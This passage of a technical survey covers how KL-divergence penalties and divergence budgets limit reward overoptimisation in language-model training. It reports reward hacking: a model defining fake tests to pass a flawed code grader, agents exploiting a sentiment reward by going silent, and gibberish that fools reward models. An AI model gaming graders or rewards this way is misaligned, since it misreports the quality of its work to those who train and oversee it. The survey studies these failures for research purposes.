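For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound in general. The true value can be much lower. If ordinary texts all tie at a reward of 1, as in the β example, drawing 1,000 texts adds only 0.006 nats.

Since uⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1, best-of-n cannot make any text more than n times as likely as before, however highly the text scores. With 1,000 draws, the one-in-a-million exploit appears about 0.1% of the time, and it would take about 693,000 draws to reach 50%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a high enough reward can make a text likely however rare it was. Measured by the divergence in the opposite direction, D(π₀‖π), best-of-n moves very far from the reference model, because low-scoring texts almost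 disappear. The formulas in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) give an upper bound of n − 1 − ln n for this divergence, which is 992 nats for 1,000 draws.

A hard version of the penalty forbids unlikely tokens during training. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, introduced NLPO, which does this. At each position, it finds the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, and gives every other token a probability of zero. If the most likely next words are "vehicles" at 0.6, "traffic" at 0.25 and "cars" at 0.1, a level of 0.9 allows only those three.

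NLPO initially uses the reference model's probabilities to decide which tokens are permitted, but it periodically replaces the reference model with a fresh copy of the model in training, so the permitted tokens change as that model changes. Ramamurthy and colleagues chose this because later copies have learned more about the task, but they acknowledge that this benefit must be balanced against the risk of reward hacking. A token that gradually becomes more likely can enter the permitted set, so NLPO also keeps a KL penalty towards the original model. In a test where GPT-2 had to continue film reviews positively, training without that penalty easily achieved a high score from the sentiment classifier but raised the perplexity of the text.

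### Overoptimisation under a trusted reward

Researchers need to measure the true objective at many levels of optimisation to find out whether the penalty improves text or merely slows its decline. Human ratings on that scale are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

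The gold score first rose and then fell, and simple curves described it well. With d for the square root of the divergence, and with constants a and b that differ between the two methods and between proxies, the curves are

- best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b·ln d)

Both start at zero, the average score of the unoptimised model. For best-of-n with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 with 10 draws, peaks at 1.00 with about 148, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. With larger proxy models, or proxies trained on more data, the gold score fell later and by less.

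For one question in the experiment, the model had to say what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy rated "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the winner was a fluent description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Individual questions do not follow the average curves closely. But every candidate was an ordinary sample from the reference model, so the winning tornado answer was still normal English.

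Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement or deterioration. A divergence of 6 nats can therefore be excessive for best-of-n but modest for reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot apply one method's safe limit to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against divergence.

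They then repeated the reinforcement learning with KL penalties of various weights. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early. The proxy score at a given divergence was higher with the penalty. The formula for π* may explain this, since π* has the highest mean proxy score of all models with the same divergence from the reference.

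Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, already limits how far the model can move in each update, so even the runs without a KL penalty were partly restrained. The gold model also shared its architecture with the proxies, so human judges might have found errors that it missed. Stopping at the right moment is still useful, but a developer needs a trusted measure of quality to know when to stop, and the same measure to choose β.

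Later studies found much the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, examined methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but still use β to hold it near the reference. They trained summarisers of three sizes at seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With weak penalties, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data. However, the largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three training methods.

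Rafailov and colleagues also found that models held close to the reference model relied more on length as a guide to quality. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest feature that correlates with preferred answers. If this holds generally, a strong penalty could make models rely more on some spurious correlations.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from one language model and checked the results with a stronger one. It compared penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. Reward hacking, as measured by the stronger judge, was similar at every weight. Higher weights might have prevented it, but would probably have impeded learning.

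### Less hacking and less learning

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026) shows that drawback directly. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks to correct solutions but also to any program that defined its own test function and ran it without an error. During training, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each problem) described the model as an expert programmer. They then tested the model on 150 new problems under that prompt and three others, one of which explicitly told it not to hack the reward.

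Each cell of the table gives the percentage of problems the model solved, followed by the percentage for which it gave a wrong solution along with a fake test.

| Training | Programmer prompt | No system prompt | "Helpful assistant" prompt | Anti-hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 / 0.0 | 43.3 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 39.3 / 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 45.4 / 49.8 | 43.3 / 41.8 | 43.3 / 54.7 | 44.0 / 53.6 |
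| With the usual KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 40.7 / 0.0 | 42.0 / 0.0 | 38.9 / 0.0 | 39.6 / 0.0 |
| With a KL penalty only under no system prompt, weight 0.05 | 44.2 / 0.2 | 45.1 / 0.0 | 42.7 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 |

Without a penalty, the model solved 45.4% of the problems under the programmer prompt and cheated on nearly all the rest. The usual penalty eliminated the cheating, but also most of the improvement in accuracy. Averaged over the four prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training, 44.0% after training without a penalty and 40.3% after training with the usual one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change.

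The effect on hacking is far too large to be chance, but the effect on accuracy is less certain. The difference of 4.5 points is about seven problems out of 150, and the accuracy of the unpenalised runs under the programmer prompt had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Still, the pattern agrees with the β example, where a weight that kept the exploit rare also left the excellent text at 7%.

The last row shows that a penalty need not reduce accuracy so much. Here, the program measured divergence on answers the model gave with no system prompt, while the reward applied under the programmer prompt. Hacking stayed at 0.2% or less, and average accuracy was 44.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model then rarely tries the exploit, so training has few chances to reinforce it. Even a weight of 0.01 kept hacking at or below 0.7% under these four prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.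 The result is promising, but it comes from one small model and one loophole.

The loophole was also an unusually favourable case for the penalty, because the untrained model never used it in the tests. A penalty that holds a model near its starting point cannot remove a fault that was there from the start. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) makes this point about answers that a flawed grader accepts, some of which are correct and some hacks. A KL penalty pulls the trained model back towards the base model's mixture of the two, which helps only if training would otherwise increase the share of hacks. In one of its experiments, training without a penalty made hacks rarer. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

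### Use of the penalty in 2025 and 2026

Developers now treat the penalty differently depending on where the reward comes from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes it as a typical part of training on a learned reward model.

Several teams have dropped the divergence penalty when training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, says that the team removed the penalty entirely because the model drifted far from the reference anyway, and because keeping a second copy of the model to compute the divergence took more computation than the team thought justified. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two other families of open models, as further cases in which developers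 omitted it.

Automatic checking removes many of the errors a learned reward would make, which weakens the case for a penalty. But an automatic check can still be flawed, as the grader in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was. A developer who sets β to zero is relying on the checker having no loophole the model can find.

The penalty is also used to keep training stable and the output varied. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained small models on mathematics with β = 0.04, the original setting in TRL, a software library for this kind of training. Training collapsed later with the penalty, but accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such mixed results, based on a theoretical analysis of a simple planning task. Without a penalty,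 the output keeps getting less varied as training goes on. Adding one preserves some of the base model's variety but loses some accuracy on the training problems. This trade-off is worthwhile if the base model is already capable, but in a weak model the penalty preserves habits that training ought to change.

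## How a small divergence budget can still be exploited

A developer can cap divergence instead of penalising it. The cap, called a *divergence budget*, is the total KL divergence allowed over a whole text or conversation. Even a budget of a few nats may not be strict. KL divergence is an average, and two papers from 2024 argue that a search can gain a lot of reward while using little of the budget. One paper is about errors in the reward and the other about errors in the reference model.

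### Rare texts with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the sum of the text's true utility and an error. How far a small divergence budget can be exploited then depends on how quickly errors in the reference model's output become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose a search moves a probability of 0.0001 onto texts whose errors are at least a million. The mean reward rises by about 100 or more. If the reference model writes such texts with probability q, and the search raises this to p without changing anything else, the divergence is

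p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If the probability of an error above t falls as 1/t², then q is 10⁻¹² and the move requires a divergence of about 0.002 nats. If it falls as exp(−t), the logarithm of p/q is almost a million and the move requires about 100 nats. The table shows the divergence needed for the same gain of 100 with errors of different sizes, and includes an intermediate tail, exp(−√t).

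| Size of error, t | Share of texts moved | Tail 1/t² | Tail exp(−√t) | Tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.13 nats | 0.94 nats | 100 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 nats | 0.10 nats | 100 nats |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000024 nats | 0.0032 nats | 100 nats |

The tails 1/t² and exp(−√t) are *heavy*, meaning they fall more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some model can exceed any chosen mean reward within any divergence budget, however small. With a *light* tail such as exp(−t), a fixed budget limits the gain, and raising the mean reward by 100 takes at least about 95 nats.

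A heavier penalty does not solve the problem for the 1/t² tail. As in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million exploit, an exploit takes over when β is less than its extra reward divided by the negative logarithm of its probability. With this tail, the ratio is t/(2 ln t), which is about 36,000 for an error of a million and keeps growing with t. For exp(−t), the ratio is 1 at every t, so any β above 1 stops exploits from taking over.

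If utility has a light tail, the models in this proof gain almost no true utility, because a divergence close to zero can hardly change its mean. Kwa and colleagues call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to the lack of improvement. In the example, 9,999 texts in 10,000 are as good as before, but a developer who watched only the reward would see a huge rise.

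### When a weaker penalty still helps

With light-tailed error, true utility can keep rising as the penalty weakens. Suppose that utility and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best model under the penalised objective raises the mean of each by 1/β. At β = 1 both means rise by 1, for a total divergence of 1 nat, and at β = 0.5 both rise by 2, for a divergence of 4 nats. If the error's standard deviation is 3, utility still rises by 1/β, but the divergence at β = 1 grows to 5 nats because the model shifts the error further.

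This depends heavily on independence, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which a text of middling quality, between −1 and 1, has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, while every other text has no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality and its tail is light. But nearly all the texts with very high scores are middling ones, so their average quality can never rise above 1, however high the score. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1.)

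The errors in real reward models are probably dependent in this way. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the trusted score fell under heavy optimisation, which independent light-tailed errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that text with a large error may tend to have features that people dislike. They also say that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

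Their proof shows that models with high reward, low divergence and no extra utility exist, but they also concede that training might not find them. They think reward and divergence would more likely rise together under an ordinary penalty, which might let utility rise too. They are more worried about a fixed cap, or a penalty that the program adjusts to hold divergence at a target. Once the reward is high, a model at the cap can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within the cap by giving up some quality elsewhere. They support this with a toy model, not a proof.

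### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were both roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light one.

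Samples of this size reveal nothing about errors that occur once in a trillion texts, so they also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the Llama model's own output. Its log probability under that model was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would cost

0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats

and raise the mean reward by only 0.026. The same divergence would be enough to keep only the best one in about 630,000 ordinary samples, which would gain far more.

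A 2026 search found gibberish strings that scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, but this does not show that the reward distribution has a heavy tail. If the reference model gave such strings a total probability of exp(−1,000), a model that always wrote them would diverge from it by about 1,000 nats, or 38 nats per point gained. The tail would be heavy only if the extra reward grew much faster than the strings' rarity.

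Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise remark that common open reward models often appear light-tailed on familiar prompts. For their experiments, they had to create heavy tails by altering the rewards or attacking the reward models. On this evidence, there is little sign of catastrophic Goodhart in the models measured so far, but it is a risk to check for with each new reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that they could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and that heavy tails are common elsewhere, so future rewards may have them.

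The simplest protection is to limit the reward for each text. If no text can earn more than 10 points above the average, moving 0.0001 of the probability to high-reward texts raises the mean reward by at most 0.001. However, the reward then no longer distinguishes between texts beyond the limit, which matters if the true objective has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent that would ignore huge losses if its reward were limited. The limit must apply to each text, because limiting the mean reward instead makes matters worse. Once the mean is near the limit, a model can improve its penalised score only by reducing divergence.

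### A reference model that only imitates people

Limiting the reward does not help if the reference model gives too much probability to bad text. The developer wants the optimised model to stay close to careful human writers, but the penalty measures its distance from a model trained to imitate them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the human writers.

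Suppose an imitator leaves a question unanswered 1% of the time, while the people it imitates never do. Its training minimises the divergence from the people to the imitator, which is only 0.01 nats here. An optimised model that exactly copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. A model that always leaves the question unanswered diverges from the imitator by only 4.6 nats.

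The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator called *Solomonoff induction*, which combines every program that could predict what people will do next. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs then gain weight when they predict well.

1. Take any program that predicts people's behaviour. Write a longer version that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to a strategy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
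2. Suppose the longer version needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the method of finding the strategy. Its starting weight is then 2⁻ᐃ times that of the original.
3. Before the event, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event occurs, the longer versions together hold at least 2⁻ᐃ of the total weight. A model that switches to the high-reward strategy therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

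If Δ is 20 bits, the switch adds at most 14 nats to the divergence. This increase happens only once, whether the model goes on to write a hundred words or a million. The same limit applies however well the people behaved, because the imitator cannot learn from their data what they would do after the new event.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. For example, every new time step is unprecedented, and one with a round number can be described in very few bits. A model with a divergence budget can imitate the reference model until such a moment and then use the whole budget at once.

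### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the reference model and the student. Whenever the student finished a reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the reply was. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

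The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token but could not find a suitable weight. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the budget into the agent's network, so that its total divergence could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

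The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many of them fit into one conversation. Suppose a normal exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while an empty one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5. A 256-token conversation can fit six normal exchanges, earning 5.4 in total, or 32 empty ones, earning 16.

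With 20 nats, the agents could establish this pattern reliably, and they also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, they could not force every reply to be empty, but they used nearly the whole budget trying and had moderate success. In both cases, most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After several empty replies, the reference model predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added very little divergence.

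Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher in each pair.

| Pair | Less optimised judged "better" | Less optimised judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model v. 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference model v. 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend no more than about 5 points either way, so chance does not explain the preferences. Although GPT-3.5-turbo was an imperfect judge, silence is an easy fault to recognise.

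A budget of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the reference model would do in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student writes "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the reference model, as the theory predicts. Their figure for teachers is a guess, since they did not count silent teachers in any data.

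### Total divergence and divergence per token

The switch to silence adds to the divergence only once, so its average per token shrinks as the conversation gets longer. A switch that adds 9 nats averages 0.035 nats per token over 256 tokens, but 0.0009 over 10,000. A limit of 0.04 nats per token would allow 400 nats in the longer conversation, enough for many such switches.

To test the effect of length, Cohen and colleagues trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens without increasing the total budget, which halved the divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, whereas it should have fallen if the average divergence per token determined how unusual the behaviour was. They recommend that developers think in terms of the total divergence. A developer who expects long conversations would need to set the budget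 for the whole conversation, which would leave less room for useful changes in each reply.

### How far the theory applies

Solomonoff induction is an idealisation that no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their negative results, but argue that a problem for such a careful predictor should worry anyone who builds increasingly careful real ones. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian predictor, and its silence may come more from language models' ordinary tendency to continue a repeated pattern than from caution about new situations. A search can exploit the excess probability whatever its cause. A better language model might have less of this fault, but the theorem would still apply to an ideal one.

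The theorem's bound may also be too large to matter for a short text. If describing the event, the reward and the search takes 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, far more than the budgets in the experiment. With a limit of 0.04 nats per token, a text could reach that divergence only after about 17,000 tokens. The argument is therefore more worrying for an agent that acts over a long period than for a program that writes one summary.

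The experiment used one small environment whose reward had an obvious loophole. Cohen and colleagues did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. They also concede that one step of the theory remains untested. In the theorem, the strategy is simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The experiment does show that 10 to 20 nats can be enough to push a real language model into a simple, repetitive pattern that a judge clearly prefers less.

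### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the reference model. Their replacement is the *pessimistic* imitator from an earlier paper, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of the most credible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

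Suppose two equally credible models of the teacher remain. One assigns a 97% chance to a reply and 3% to silence, and the other assigns 100% to a reply. An ordinary imitator averages them and gives silence a probability of 1.5%, so a model optimised against it can always be silent with a divergence of 4.2 nats. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, which is 97% for a reply and 0% for silence, and asks for help the remaining 3% of the time. Because it gives silence zero probability, no finite divergence budget allows the optimised model to be silent.

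If the set contains the correct model of the person, no action has a higher probability under the pessimistic imitator than under the person. A given budget is then at least as strict as the same budget applied to divergence from the person. A parameter α controls the size of the set. The correct model stays in the set permanently with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight, so a smaller α is safer but leads to more requests for help.

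In a simulation, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had the imitator recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible models of the employee it was imitating. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at only about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator needed help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

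These are the main costs:

- Somebody has to be available to answer, although requests become rarer with time.
- The set of candidate models must include the correct one, which is unrealistic for human writing.
- Choosing α requires an estimate of w, for which the paper has no general method.
- The proven limit on requests is very weak. It applies to the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities, and with equal starting weights it comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the restaurant simulation.
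- Nobody yet knows how to approximate the method for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models together, but hesitate to recommend it where a failure could be catastrophic.
- An optimised model that may do only what people might do also loses some of the benefits of going beyond them.

### Stricter measures of distance

Another repair keeps the reference model and replaces KL divergence with a measure that penalises very unlikely text more heavily. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

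χ²(π‖π₀) = Σₓ π(x) [π(x)/π₀(x) − 1]

In the example of errors of a million with a 1/t² tail, the search makes the bad texts 100 million times as likely. This adds 18.4 nats for one text in 10,000, so the KL divergence is about 0.002 nats overall. The chi-squared divergence is 0.0001 × 100 million, or 10,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the fact that KL divergence is never larger than chi-squared divergence, so limiting chi-squared divergence also limits KL divergence.

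The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* depends on this measure. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference model's output, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

with each gain in standard deviations of its own reward. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations. With a chi-squared divergence of 9, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.8)/0.8, or 0.25. With a divergence of 25, the bound is −1.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

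The best model under a chi-squared limit also has a different form. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that its probability for a text is proportional to

π₀(x) · max[r(x) − c, 0]

where r(x) is now the text's reward and c is a threshold that depends on the limit. The weight grows in proportion to the reward above c, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

The difference is large in the earlier example, where the reward is 1 for ordinary text, 2 for an excellent text and 5 for a one-in-a-million exploit. No KL penalty raised the excellent text's share of the output much above 15%. A chi-squared limit with c = 0.98 raises it to 34% and keeps the exploit's share at 0.013%. The limit works because the exploit is 10,000 times rarer than the excellent text, while its reward exceeds the threshold by only a few times as much. If the two were equally common, the exploit would dominate under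 this limit too.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with language models, the improvement was much smaller. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy, and chose the best penalty weight for each method. The median true reward was 16.37 for the reference model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.27 with KL and 0.07 with chi-squared, so the gain in stability is clearer than the gain in reward. They also found that sufficiently strong optimisation could exploit the large reward model, so it was an imperfect stand-in for true reward.

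A chi-squared penalty has its own drawbacks. The recommended weight depends on r, which the developer can estimate only with trusted ratings, and the theorem does not guarantee that any improvement is possible. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows that choosing β still involves a trade-off between learning and avoiding overoptimisation. For agents that act in an environment, Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence over the situations the agent reaches as well as its actions, and estimating this divergence requires training an extra network.

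The chi-squared divergence also fails for some heavy tails, because its guarantee requires the proxy's variance to be finite. If the probability of an error above t falls as 1/t¹·⁵, the variance is infinite. Raising the average proxy score by 100 then takes a divergence of 10 with errors of a million, but only 0.01 with errors of a trillion. Zhang, Li and colleagues study a wider family, the *Rényi divergences*, whose order sets how heavily they penalise large probability ratios. KL divergence is the limit at order 1, and order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). They prove that any order above 1 limits the reward for tails such as exp(−√t), but the proof does not cover tails as heavy as 1/t². In their experiments, higher orders kept the proxy closer to a trusted reward than KL did.

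They also find that best-of-n sampling avoids the problem for the tails they study, because the reward can grow only as a power of ln n. The reason is that best-of-n can make any text at most n times as likely. With 1,000 draws, a text that the reference model writes once in a trillion times appears at most once in a billion, so a reward error of a million on that text adds at most 0.001 to the mean.

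Switching to a different measure of divergence does not necessarily make the limit stricter. *Total variation distance* measures only how much probability has moved, so moving 0.0001 onto texts that the reference model would never write uses as much of the budget as moving it onto common ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the reference model imitates people perfectly.

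Even a strict measure of this kind penalises text only for being unlikely. In the Mill Lane example, always writing the gibberish summary produces about 7.5 times as much KL divergence as always writing the false one. The chi-squared divergences are 999 and 1.5, a ratio of more than 600. The stricter measure is far better at keeping out the gibberish, but the false summary still produces little divergence.

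## Writing language and format rules into the reward

A divergence penalty discourages every departure from the reference model. Developers who want to prevent a specific departure can instead add a rule against it to the reward. The best-documented example concerns the language that reasoning models reason in. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning often drifts into a different language from the question, or into a mixture of languages.

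### Why the reasoning changes language

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded only for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between set markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which covered several languages, especially these two.

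*Magistral* reports that responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words but were coherent, so this fault is different from gibberish. The true objective includes reasoning that the user can read and check, which a reward for the answer alone does not measure. Switching languages does not lower that reward if the answer stays correct, and training reinforces any switch that makes a correct answer more likely.

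This effect can be strong. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 500,000 worked examples in English and 50,000 in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. On problems in those five languages, the model then wrote an average of 83% of its lines of reasoning in the language of the question. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, this fell to 1% because the model went back to English. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 21% to 33% over the same training.

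The drift is not inevitable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. The original models never used Greek in 1,000 pieces of reasoning, even for Greek questions, whereas the fine-tuned ones reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. After further reinforcement learning with no reward for language, one model still did so 98.2% of the time. One possible reason is the training data. The worked examples in their main corpus were in Greek, whereas in the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, English examples outnumbered all the others by ten to one.

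### Four language rules

DeepSeek's rule for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, measures the share of words in the target language:

language reward = (words of reasoning in the target language) / (all words of reasoning)

The training program adds this share directly to the rest of the reward.

*Magistral* uses a classifier instead. Its developers translated 10% of their English problems into six other languages. For each response, a program strips mathematical notation and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then runs fastText, a small text classifier, on each. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. A response in the required format gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct and another 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all classified as the same language.

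These weights give correctness priority over language consistency. A correct answer with mixed-language reasoning earns 1.0, while a wrong answer with single-language reasoning earns 0.2. Mixing languages would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 11 percentage points (0.1/0.9) to make up for the lost bonus.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a much harsher rule when training on a reward model's scores. If the prompt is entirely in English and the reasoning or the answer contains any non-English token, the response receives the lowest score in the batch minus 10. The reward model's scores are unbounded, so a fixed penalty might not outweigh a high score.

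A penalty this large also affects how training treats the responses that were not penalised. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven English responses score 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and an eighth scores 6 but contains a Chinese word. If the lowest score in the batch is −4, the eighth response receives −14 and falls from 1.8 standard deviations above the group's mean to 2.6 below. The worst English response rises from 1.4 below the mean to just above it, so training no longer discourages it.

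Taken literally, the rule would also penalise a correct French translation requested in English, so it suits only prompts that call for an English answer.

The fourth rule checks the writing system. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The main reward used a sentence encoder to measure how close the output was in meaning to a reference text. The encoder handles several languages, so text that mixed them could still score well. The researchers therefore added a check based on Unicode, which gives each script its own ranges of character numbers. Text that passes the check scores 1, and mixed text scores 0.

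The language rule is a soft penalty, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues call it a hard constraint. The reward adds the similarity and language scores, weighted 1.5 and 1.0. A mixed text with a similarity score of 0.9 therefore earns 1.35, more than the 1.30 earned by a text that passes the language check with a similarity score of 0.2.

The table compares the four rules. The last column is for a 500-word response in which 5 words are in the wrong language and a different script.

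| Source | What the rule checks | Score | Effect of the 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Each word of the reasoning | Share of words in the target language | Reward falls by 0.01 |
| *Magistral* | Problem, reasoning and answer, each as a whole | 0.1 if all three are in one language | Probably none |
| Wang, Lee and colleagues | Each token of the response to an English prompt | Batch's lowest score minus 10 if any token is not English | Full penalty |
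| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Each character | 1 if consistent, 0 if mixed | Reward falls by 1 |

No single rule suits every case. A script check reliably separates Tibetan from Chinese but cannot separate French from English, because they share an alphabet. A rule that penalises even one foreign word also penalises legitimate foreign names. Rewarding the share of words in the target language is more tolerant of such names, but padding can raise that share. If 600 of 1,000 words are in the target language, adding 1,000 words of filler in that language raises the share from 60% to 80% without removing any of the 400 foreign words.

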